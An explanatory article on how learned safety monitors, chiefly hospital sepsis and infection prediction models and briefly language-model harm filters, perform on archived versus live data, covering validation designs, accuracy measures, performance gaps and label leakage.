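# Retrospective and prospective performance of learned safety monitors

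## What a learned monitor is and how it is tested

A learned safety monitor is a classifier that developers train on labelled past cases to score new cases for danger. When a score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Hospitals use such monitors to detect sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Companies that run language models use them to flag dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

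Before a monitor goes into use, its developers usually test it on stored cases whose outcomes they already know, which is called retrospective validation. Once the monitor is running, it handles cases whose outcomes are not yet known, and its performance may be different, often worse. The performance gap is the retrospective figure minus the prospective (live) figure for the same model and measure. Most evidence on this gap comes from medicine, because researchers there have repeatedly tested the same models in different hospitals.

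### From past cases to an alarm

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-records company Epic Systems, is a good example of a learned monitor. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in and around Boston, built its own copy. Epic supplied the list of inputs (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures) and the design, a large set of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. The hospitals supplied data from about 250,000 adult visits in the first five months of 2023.

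Each of those visits was labeled as sepsis or no sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition, a rule that a computer can apply to the medical record. Roughly, a patient counts as septic if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function was getting worse at about the same time. Wong and colleagues point out that this rule misses patients whose sepsis was never treated. The labels therefore partly reflect whether staff suspected sepsis.

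Training adjusts the trees until septic visits tend to score higher than others. The model gives every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 60 means more risk than a score of 50, but it does not mean a 60% risk. Each health system picks its own threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to reassess the patient and perhaps order tests or start antibiotics.

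A filter for a language model has the same parts. The past cases are messages or whole conversations, and the labels are judgements by people or another model about which ones were harmful. The system often responds automatically, by blocking the answer or passing the conversation to a human reviewer. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, but nobody may ever learn whether a question about toxins came from a student or from someone planning to poison a person.

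Developers build these AI monitors in three ways:

- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal numerical states while the model processes a text. It costs very little to run, since the model computes those states anyway, but it works only for the model whose states it learned to read.
- A fine-tuned classifier is a separate language model, often a smaller one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples until it gives a harm score. It reads the text itself, so it can sit in front of any model, at the price of a second model run.
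- A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions about what to flag. Nobody trains it on labelled cases for the job, so it is a learned monitor only in a loose sense. Its developers do usually reword the instructions until it does well on a labelled set, and rewording can fit the quirks of that set just as training can.

### The measures

Nearly all the usual measures are calculated from four counts. The table below uses figures from three Boston-area hospitals, which Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the same Epic model, without local retraining, at a threshold of 25. Each case is one hospital stay. The counts for stays without sepsis are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

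| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alarm | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, 1,049 of 31,950 stays, or 3.3%. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the monitor flags, 650 of 1,049, or 62%. The miss rate is the remainder, 38%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 3,830 of 30,900, or 12.4%. Medical papers more often give its complement, specificity, which is 87.6% here. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are correct, 650 of 4,480, or 14.5%. That is about six false alarms for every correct one, mostly because sepsis is rare.

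Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish sensitivity from PPV by what each is conditioned on. Sensitivity is conditioned on the outcome, which nobody knows when the monitor gives its score, while PPV is conditioned on the alarm, which the nurse can observe. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is of little use when the danger is rare. The monitor in the table is about 87% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 97% accurate.

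Unlike all of these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stays in the table form about 32 million pairs of one stay with sepsis and one without. Tuttle and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86, so the stay with sepsis had the higher score in roughly 86% of those pairs.

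But the AUROC depends a good deal on choices unrelated to the model, including the label and what counts as a case. Dutta and colleagues checked one set of scores against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. For the figure of 0.86, the analysts used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay. Clinicians could not make that selection at the bedside, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis and when. When the same team tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%. Developers of a language-model filter face a similar choice, since they can count messages, conversations or users. A retrospective figure and a live figure are therefore comparable only if both tests used the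 same label and the same unit.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The sizes are right if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match observed frequencies. If such a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a later group of 894 women, its AUROC was high, at 0.91, but the women had 23% more cancers than its predicted risks added up to. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but make the model useless for deciding on surgery.

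The Brier score combines order and size in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The score also depends on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the average risk π has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive, 0.09 when one in ten is, and about 0.03 at the sepsis rate in the table. A score of 0.03 may therefore come from an excellent model or from one that gives every case the same risk. The usual remedy is to divide the model's score by this baseline score and subtract the result from 1. Calibration and the Brier score both require probabilities, so someone must first convert a 0–100 sepsis score, or a language model's verdict of "probably harmful", into a probability.

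### The tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is to score a monitor on its own training cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how misleading this can be. They drew many smaller samples from a trial with about 20,000 trauma patients and fitted a model to each, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. The model trained on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815, while those trained on the small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training cases. The models had overfitted, meaning that they had fitted chance patterns in their samples.

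Developers catch this with a random held-out split, in which they set aside a random share of the cases, train on the rest and test on the cases they set aside. This is the standard test in machine learning, but Collins and colleagues criticize it because it wastes data in small datasets and researchers can quietly repeat the split until they like the result. They prefer bootstrapping, which trains the model many times on random resamples of the full dataset and measures how far performance drops outside each resample. Neither method can expose a problem that affects the whole dataset, because the test cases come from the same place and the same months as the training cases.

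Developers can also see the effect of changes such as new treatments, different patients or a new way of filling in forms by testing on a later time period. The hospital, its equipment and most of its practices stay the same, which is probably why the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* ranks this as a weak design.

Testing at another site is the main form of external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or group that did not supply the training data. Some models do well on such tests. Collins and colleagues describe a British model for predicting which covid-19 patients would deteriorate, built on data from 74,944 people in nine regions. Its developers repeatedly trained it on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. But Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023)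 argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result at one new site only shows how the model performed in that place and period. They would drop the phrase "externally valid" because patients, measurements and habits differ between sites and keep changing.

Every test described so far can run on archived data. In a silent trial, which software engineers call shadow deployment, the monitor scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on the scores. The data arrive as they will in use, with late laboratory results, empty fields and odd file formats. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, mention a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that performed worse in its silent trial. The trial data differed from the training data in the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format. Archived cases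 from the new population might have shown the shift in age, but the format problem could easily have stayed hidden until the model ran on live data.

A silent trial cannot show how people respond to alerts, so testing that requires live use. Wong and colleagues studied the Epic model across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems where staff received the alerts, which let them measure how many alerts a working hospital would have to handle. Live use also makes accuracy harder to measure. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was not large.

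Only a randomised trial can show whether the alarm makes patients better off. Researchers give the alarm to some patients or wards and not to others, then compare deaths or other outcomes. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and an AUROC is no substitute for doing so. A monitor might identify septic patients very well and still save nobody if it mostly flags people whom doctors are already treating. Joshi and colleagues strongly emphasise this point, but they also acknowledge that such trials are expensive and want developers to learn as much as they can from silent trials first.

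### What "prospective" can mean

Researchers use "prospective" to mean at least three things: that the model computed its scores on live data, that the outcomes were still unknown when the data were collected, or that people saw the output and acted on it.

A study can be prospective in some of these senses but not others. At Mass General Brigham, the model scored patients live, before anyone knew their outcomes, and staff did not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues call their study prospective. The hospitals in the table of counts also scored patients live in silent mode, but Tuttle and colleagues call theirs a retrospective cohort study, presumably because they went back to the scores afterwards. The study at four health systems was prospective in all three senses. A research team can also recruit patients, wait for their outcomes and only then run the model on the finished database, in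 which case the data collection is prospective but the model never runs on live data.

Live scoring exposes faults in the data feed. When outcomes are still unknown, nobody can select or clean cases with the answer in mind. Having staff act on the monitor's output brings in human behaviour, which is the purpose of that step, but their actions can also change the outcomes used as labels. Strictly, prospective validation requires live data and unknown outcomes, whether or not anyone acts, so the Tufts study counts, however it is described.

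Most external validation is retrospective. It usually relies on data that already exist or are easy to collect locally, according to Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. Typically, a second hospital exports its old records and runs the model on them. The patients are new, but by then late results have been added to their records and errors may have been corrected. Riley and colleagues ask researchers to use only the information the model would have had at the moment of use, so that a model meant for the day before surgery gets no readings from the operation itself, but old records do not always make this possible.

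A retrospective external test is therefore indirect evidence about live use, and a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. There is little reason to expect a monitor that fails on another hospital's archive to do better on that hospital's live patients, but one that passes may still fail on the live feed. Passes are probably also overrepresented in the published results, since Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are slower to publish a test that their own model failed.

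## How much performance falls in new settings

Most published models never get an external test. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) reports external tests for only 32 of 127 newly developed models that predict patients' risks. In 22 of those cases, the testers had no part in building the model. In the Tufts PACE registry, a catalogue of prediction models for heart and vascular disease, 58% of the 1,382 models had no external validation by 2017.

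External tests are just as scarce in intensive care. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of machine-learning models that use routine hospital records to warn of death, sepsis, kidney injury and similar events. Only 84 of the studies (15%) included a test at another hospital. That share rose from 7% of the studies published in 2018 to about 24% of the most recent ones.

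### The average fall

In the 82 intensive-care studies that reported an AUROC for both tests, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in the external test than in the internal one (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). With that drop, a model that ranked 85 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly at its original hospital would rank about 81 correctly at the new one. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, while 5.5% gained more than 0.05. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which would lower a perfect model's AUROC from 1 to 0.609, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

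Older surveys found similar falls. The median fall in the 2015 survey was 0.05, or 0.04 when some of the original authors took part in the test. Nineteen models lost at least 0.03 and none gained that much. In the Tufts registry, the median AUROC was 0.77 on the developers' own data and 0.73 in external tests. These losses are larger than they look. Guessing scores 0.5, so a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 loses a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

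Some of the loss measured at a new hospital comes from an inflated internal score. Developers often try several algorithms, and Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in the internal test. The best of several scores is partly luck, which does not carry over to new patients. The internal score also depends on whether the test uses a random sample or later data. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model that reads doctors' notes at a New York hospital group and predicts, among other things, which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.841 on a random held-out sample and 0.802 on notes from a later period. Anyone who used the first figure as the baseline for a test at another hospital would wrongly attribute to that hospital a drop of about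 0.04 that had already occurred in New York.

The rest of the loss depends partly on how different the new patients are. The Tufts researchers sorted 1,702 external tests by how closely the patients and their treatment resembled those in the original study. The median model lost about 4% of its advantage over guessing in closely related groups, 9% in related groups and 17% in distantly related ones.

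The AUROC also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, cites the Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the deep veins. The score was meant for outpatients, and it did only slightly better than chance among patients already in hospital. Ranking patients who are all seriously ill is harder than ranking a mixture of sick and fairly healthy people. For the same reason, a model can do better when it is used on a more varied group, which may explain some of the gains in the intensive-care review.

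The intensive-care average may be too optimistic for an ordinary hospital. Of the 84 externally validated studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU or both, which are public American datasets, and 36 used no other data. Many researchers have worked with these datasets and know their quirks, so moving a model from one to the other is probably easier than moving it to an unfamiliar hospital. The 14 studies that used neither dataset were too few for Rockenschaub and colleagues to compare reliably with the rest.

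### The spread between settings

The average fall in performance is a poor guide to how a model will do at a particular hospital. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's AUROC varies between settings. They used 469 models from the Tufts registry, which had 1,603 external validations in total but a median of only two per model. For each model, the researchers estimated τ (tau), the standard deviation of its true AUROC between settings, excluding chance variation from small samples. On average, τ was 0.055.

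From τ one can calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the AUROC in the next setting 95% of the time. It is roughly

μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + s²)

where μ is the model's average AUROC so far and s is the standard error of that average. More validations shrink s towards zero, but they do not change τ. If τ is 0.05, the interval is therefore at least 0.1 wide on either side, however many validations there have been. A model that averages 0.70 could score 0.60 in one hospital, which van Leeuwen and colleagues consider poor, and 0.80 in another, which is quite good. With only two validations, s is at least 0.035 and the interval widens to about 0.12 on either side.

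Standard methods tend to understate this uncertainty, because two results are too few to estimate τ. If the two are close together, the estimate is near zero and the model looks stable. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead started from the values of τ across all 469 models and adjusted for each model's own results. In cross-validation, their intervals contained the new AUROC almost as often as they should, while the usual methods greatly understated the uncertainty for models with fewer than five validations.

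Based on these surveys, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 on its developers' data will probably score roughly 0.80 at a new hospital, but anything from 0.70 to 0.90 would be unsurprising.

Heart-disease models are mostly simple regression formulas, so complex learned monitors might behave differently. The little direct evidence suggests that their performance varies at least as much. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a single study of the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

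Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report only an average and its confidence interval. That interval shows how precisely the average is known, so it narrows as studies accumulate, even if their results vary widely. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would likely fall, was much wider, from 0.660 to 0.983, so the next sepsis model could be nearly perfect or not much better than the first Epic model.

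That interval covers differences between models as well as between settings, so it is not directly comparable with the one from the heart-disease models. A hospital that already has several test results for a particular model can expect a narrower range. The true average in new hospitals is probably lower than 0.913, because most of the 34 studies were retrospective and Lee and colleagues generally took the best or main model from each. Up to 17 of the studies also used the same few public datasets, so the evidence comes from fewer independent groups of patients than the number of studies implies.

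A second review of sepsis models, *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, covers 91 studies and shows that measured performance depends on how researchers test the models. When they tested models only at a fixed time before sepsis began, the median AUROC was 0.886 at six hours and 0.861 at twelve. When they used data from other hospitals and scored the whole stay, as a live monitor must, the median was 0.783.

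The same review reports a utility score, which adds points for timely alarms and deducts them for late, missed and false ones. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score zero. The median score was 0.381 in internal tests and −0.164 in external ones, so by this measure the typical model at a new hospital did worse than having no monitor, even though its AUROC was still well above chance. The medians come from different sets of studies, so differences between the models may explain some of the drop.

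### Epic's hospital tools

Epic's prediction tools are a useful test case because the company publishes its own performance figures and many hospitals have checked them. Patel and colleagues found 22 independent studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and pooled the results for the five tools with more than one study. The table compares these averages with Epic's own AUROCs. Some hospitals appear more than once because they tested separate groups of patients.

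| Tool | Epic's figure | Independent average | Independent results | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.58–0.65 |

All five averages are below Epic's figures, but the reasons differ. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because so many are very ill. The third study included 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, which is about half as far below Epic's figure as the average is. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, comes from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The readmission tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on ordinary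 inpatients at three Duke University hospitals, in line with Epic's 0.73.

That explanation does not apply to the sepsis model. All 11 results are below Epic's range, and they come from general inpatients, more than 900,000 in total. One cause was that the model's inputs included treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, held up well on average. It may help that hospitals record these events reliably, whereas a sepsis diagnosis depends on the definition used. A clear outcome is probably not enough to prevent a fall in performance, though, because Rockenschaub and colleagues found practically no difference in the average fall between models that predicted death and those that predicted other events. The index's performance also varied between hospitals. Within one hospital group in Connecticut,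 its AUROC was 0.85 at one hospital and 0.72 at another.

Of the 15 results for the deterioration index, six come from studies that Patel and colleagues class as prospective and nine from retrospective studies. The simple average is 0.78 in both groups. This tool's performance depended far more on the hospital than on whether the study was prospective, though the groups differ in other ways and "prospective" can mean several things.

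### From stored data to live data

Few researchers have isolated the effect of live data, which requires testing the same model in the same hospital on stored cases and then on new ones. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) came closest to separating that effect from the effect of a new place. The team worked mostly at Dedalus, a health-software company, and trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at each of three German hospitals.

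At the end of a patient's stay, the average AUROC was 0.948 on stored data and 0.942 on live data. When the team ran each hospital's live data through the models trained at the other two, the average fell to 0.863. Moving to another hospital therefore lowered AUROC by about 0.08, compared with less than 0.01 for moving from stored to live data.

A score at discharge comes too late to serve as a warning, but the averages at the end of the first day were also almost identical, at 0.830 and 0.831. Individual models changed more than the averages did. At one hospital, the first-day AUROC for delirium fell from 0.853 to 0.809.

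A Duke model for predicting deaths in hospital also performed about as well in new settings as on held-out cases. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, trained it on admissions to one hospital in 2014 and 2015, using only information recorded before the decision to admit. The AUROC was 0.87 on held-out cases, 0.85 on stored cases from the same hospital in 2018, and 0.89 and 0.84 at two other hospitals in the group. In a two-month silent trial in 2019, it was 0.86.

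That trial included only 84 deaths, so the live AUROC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.83 to 0.90. The model also ran at five each morning on the previous day's admissions, so the data had between 5 and 29 hours to reach the system. A monitor that has to react within minutes could not wait that long. The AUROC was stable, but the alarms became less useful. At a threshold that caught 60% of deaths, the PPV fell from 12% to 8.5%, mainly because fewer patients died.

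A model that predicts death after surgery had a larger drop in performance when it went live at the University of California, Los Angeles. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, report an AUROC of 0.925 for the original version and 0.870 for the live one. The decline was statistically significant and at least as large as the typical loss at a new hospital, though they call it modest. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the original version ranked the two in the wrong order 7.5% of the time, and the live version did so 13% of the time.

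The team had to cut the inputs from 58 to 32 for the live version, partly because the live data system had limited capacity. Two of the dropped inputs, the procedure code and the case number, did not exist until after the operation. The live version also covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals, while the original test included outpatients, who are much less likely to die. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the decline to these changes. The study cannot separate the effect of losing inputs, which was a result of going live, from the effect of the change in patients, which was not.

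*DEPLOYR*, a paper about Stanford software for running models inside a live medical record, reports a more consistent fall. In a five-week silent trial, researchers tested 12 models that predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live cases than on stored ones from the same hospital, by between 0.01 and 0.08 (0.047 on average). The researchers suggest that patients or practices had changed, that some of the stored data were not available in time for live predictions, or that the live data did not quite match the format the models had learned. Since all 12 used the same software and much of the same data, they may share a single fault and should not count as 12 independent results.

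The choice of measure can determine whether performance appears to fall. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports that the AUROC fell from 0.951 on stored data to 0.868 on live data. The paper still calls the performance similar because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.886 to 0.908. That measure combines PPV and sensitivity, and it tends to rise when the predicted outcome becomes more common. The predicted outcome was a good recovery, and 56% of patients in the live test avoided serious complications, compared with 48% before. The rise may therefore reflect healthier patients, even as the model became worse at distinguishing those who would recover well from those who would not.

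### Which models get a live test

These comparisons come from a small and unusual group of models. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) covers 1,063 studies, but only 51 (4.8%) combined prospectively collected data with a test at another site or in a later period. Even in some of those, the model may have been run on a finished database. Prospective evaluation is also rare for commercial products. Sun and colleagues cite a survey of 130 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which 126 of the evaluations were retrospective.

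The models that developers choose to run live are usually those with good results on stored data. The German team, for example, set minimum standards that its models had to meet before they could trigger alerts. This selection can bias the average gap between stored-data and live results in either direction. A high score may mean that the model is better and will hold up well, in which case the gap is smaller than for a typical model. The score may also be partly luck, in which case the live score will be lower even if nothing else changes.

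The hospitals are also unusual. Duke, Stanford and the University of California all had engineers who could build and maintain a live data feed, and the people who ran the tests knew the models well, so they could fix many faults before the test began. A hospital that buys a finished product and has no such team should probably expect a larger drop in performance.

Hospitals tested Epic's tools, by contrast, because they were already in wide use, and several of the tools did much worse than the company had reported. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Epic's tools were also tested at new hospitals, while most of the models in the live comparisons were tested where they were developed. But who runs the test seems to matter. In the Tufts registry, models kept about 10 percentage points more of their advantage over guessing when their developers reported the external test in the original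 paper than when unconnected researchers published it separately.

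## Information that archived data contain and live monitors lack

A model's performance can fall in live use because the patients have changed or because the data reach the model in a different state. Most live tests mix the two causes, since the stored cases come from an earlier period and a different database. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated them at the University of Michigan's hospital.

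Their model estimates daily how likely each patient is to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals and can be fatal. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its 8,070 inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has received a certain drug or stayed on a certain ward. The team trained the model on 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017, of which 1,589 included an infection. From July 2020 to June 2021, they tested it in a silent trial on 26,864 stays.

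### Splitting the gap

The training data came from a research warehouse, a database that the university keeps for studies. Software copies the hospital's records every night, reworks them twice and loads them into the warehouse, usually between a day and a week after staff entered them. That is too late for a model that scores today's patients, so the team built a second route, which fetched current drugs, vital signs and ward locations in less than eight hours, the length of a nursing shift. Information about earlier stays still came mostly from the warehouse.

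When the live year was over, the researchers went back to the warehouse and extracted the records of the same patients for the same days. They then had three datasets to run the model on:

- the old archive, with warehouse records from 2019–20
- the new archive, with warehouse records from 2020–21
- the live feed, with the data that the model received during 2020–21.

The two archives come from the same database but different years, so a difference between them is an effect of time. Ötles and colleagues call this temporal shift. The new archive and the live feed cover the same patients on the same days, so a difference between them comes from the way the data reached the model, which is infrastructure shift. If P is the model's performance on a dataset, the performance gap is

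gap = P(old archive) − P(live feed)

Subtracting P(new archive) and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap into the two effects:

gap = [P(old archive) − P(new archive)] + [P(new archive) − P(live feed)]

A positive number in the results table always means a loss. The signs are reversed for the Brier score because a lower score is better.

| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Old archive | 0.778 | 0.163 |
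| New archive | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| Loss from time | −0.005 | 0.023 |
| Loss from infrastructure | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Total gap | 0.011 | 0.026 |

The AUROC rose slightly with the passing of a year and fell by more with the move to the live feed. The researchers had not particularly expected either result. Changes in patients and practices, the usual explanation for a fall in performance, do not explain this one.

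These differences are small, though, and they come from only 157 infections in the old archive and 188 in the live year. The 95% confidence interval for the total AUROC gap, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero, so the live model may have ranked patients just as well as before. The infrastructure loss alone was not statistically significant either. That test may have been weaker than necessary because the team resampled each dataset independently, even though the new archive and the live feed contain the same patients. Resampling the same patients from both would have cancelled some of the chance variation.

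An ordinary change of year can also move the AUROC this much. On warehouse records from 2018–19 it was 0.794, which is 0.016 higher than on records from the same database a year later. The live year fell during the covid-19 pandemic, which the researchers suspect made infections easier to predict. Without the pandemic, the passage of time might have lowered the AUROC more.

The Brier score gives the opposite result. Time accounts for 0.023 of the total of 0.026, or almost 90%, and the confidence interval for the total (0.016 to 0.110) excludes zero. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but the sizes of its scores had drifted.

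The scores were poor probabilities to begin with. At an infection rate of 0.7%, a model that gave everyone the average risk would have a Brier score of about 0.007, and Michigan's figures are more than twenty times that. Since over 99% of patients never had the infection, a Brier score of 0.163 means that their scores were typically around 0.4. The scores were this high partly because the team used each patient's highest daily score. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems too favorable.

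Upward drift in scores matters even if a hospital never treats them as probabilities, because its alarm threshold stays fixed. At a threshold based on scores from 2018–19, the PPV was 3.6% in the old archive and 2.6% in the live year, even though infections were slightly more common that year.

### Where the infrastructure loss arose

To find the source of the loss, the researchers compared the inputs for each patient and day in the new archive and the live feed. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many inputs also have so little weight that an error in them hardly changes the score. The scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.9.

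The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers, so some patients had no live score on those days. In 46 stays, the highest live score and the highest archive score differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those patients had been in hospital during many of the failed runs. An archive has no such outages, so a retrospective test cannot include them. But they affected only 0.2% of stays and probably explain little of the average loss.

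The team then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the archive version and measured the AUROC again. They did this for July to December 2020, before most of the failed runs, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

| Inputs taken from the archive | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.769 |
| Drugs in earlier stays | 0.787 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 |
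| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 |

The archive version of the vital signs lowered the AUROC by 0.003, so the gain of 0.003 from the ward locations may well be noise. The gain of 0.018 from the medication history is much larger and exceeds the total infrastructure loss of 0.016, though that total covers the full year and the archive versions of some other inputs slightly reduced performance.

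Medication history covers the previous 90 days, but the warehouse runs up to a week behind, so the team had to fill in the most recent days from the live tables. The history might therefore be incomplete for a patient who went home last week and came back today. The model also relied on codes that identify which earlier visits were inpatient stays, and those codes can change afterwards.

Other records change too, and the archive keeps the final version of each entry, often under the original time. Staff may measure a patient's blood pressure at 8 a.m. and enter it at 2 p.m. with the earlier time. A later search for the data available at noon will return that reading, but a model running at noon did not have it. At Michigan, the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Doctors revise the start and end dates of drugs, and laboratories rename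 tests when a first result leads to further tests. A patient's recorded body mass index or home county can also change during a stay as staff complete the record.

Some of these differences are easy to fix. Both routes received the same ward locations but converted them into different codes, and running the same conversion software on both would solve that. Records that staff keep revising are harder to handle. The team replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel or change, with the record of drugs that nurses had given. These inputs stay the same, but the model receives them later.

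These results come from one model at one hospital, where researchers were looking for exactly these faults. The infrastructure loss could be larger than 0.016 elsewhere. The Stanford models for blood tests lost about three times as much on average when they went live, perhaps partly for the same reason.

### Label leakage in the first Epic sepsis model

Backfilled records reach a live model too late. With label leakage, the information can arrive on time but still be useless as a warning, because inputs such as an order for antibiotics already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model scores well by repeating that suspicion.

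The first Epic sepsis model was especially prone to this because of how Epic built it. Epic trained a logistic regression on pooled records from three health organisations to predict which patients the hospital would bill for sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. The model's inputs included antibiotics. According to Tech Brew (2021), Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at Michigan, described it as "trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

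Suppose a doctor examines a feverish, confused patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 10:10. The model's next score, at 10:20, jumps because the orders are now in the record, and this triggers an alert. At 11:00 a lab result shows kidney failure, and the patient meets the official definition of sepsis. In a retrospective evaluation, the model has predicted sepsis 40 minutes early, even though the alert came 10 minutes after the doctor ordered treatment.

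Training encourages models to rely on doctors' actions. Doctors are fairly good at recognising sepsis, so an antibiotic order is one of the best clues in the record, and any method that minimises errors on past cases will give it a large weight. The clue also works on new patients, because live records contain the same orders. A leaky model can therefore have the same AUROC in a silent trial as in the archive, even if its alerts give doctors no new information. Testers can detect this leakage only if they account for when the doctor first acted.

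In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's own figures. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

The model flagged the other 843 patients, but doctors were already treating 660 of them promptly, nearly four in five. Only the remaining 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise and whom clinicians might otherwise miss. If so, the 183 are the relevant patients, and the hospital had to alert staff about 38 patients to find each of them.

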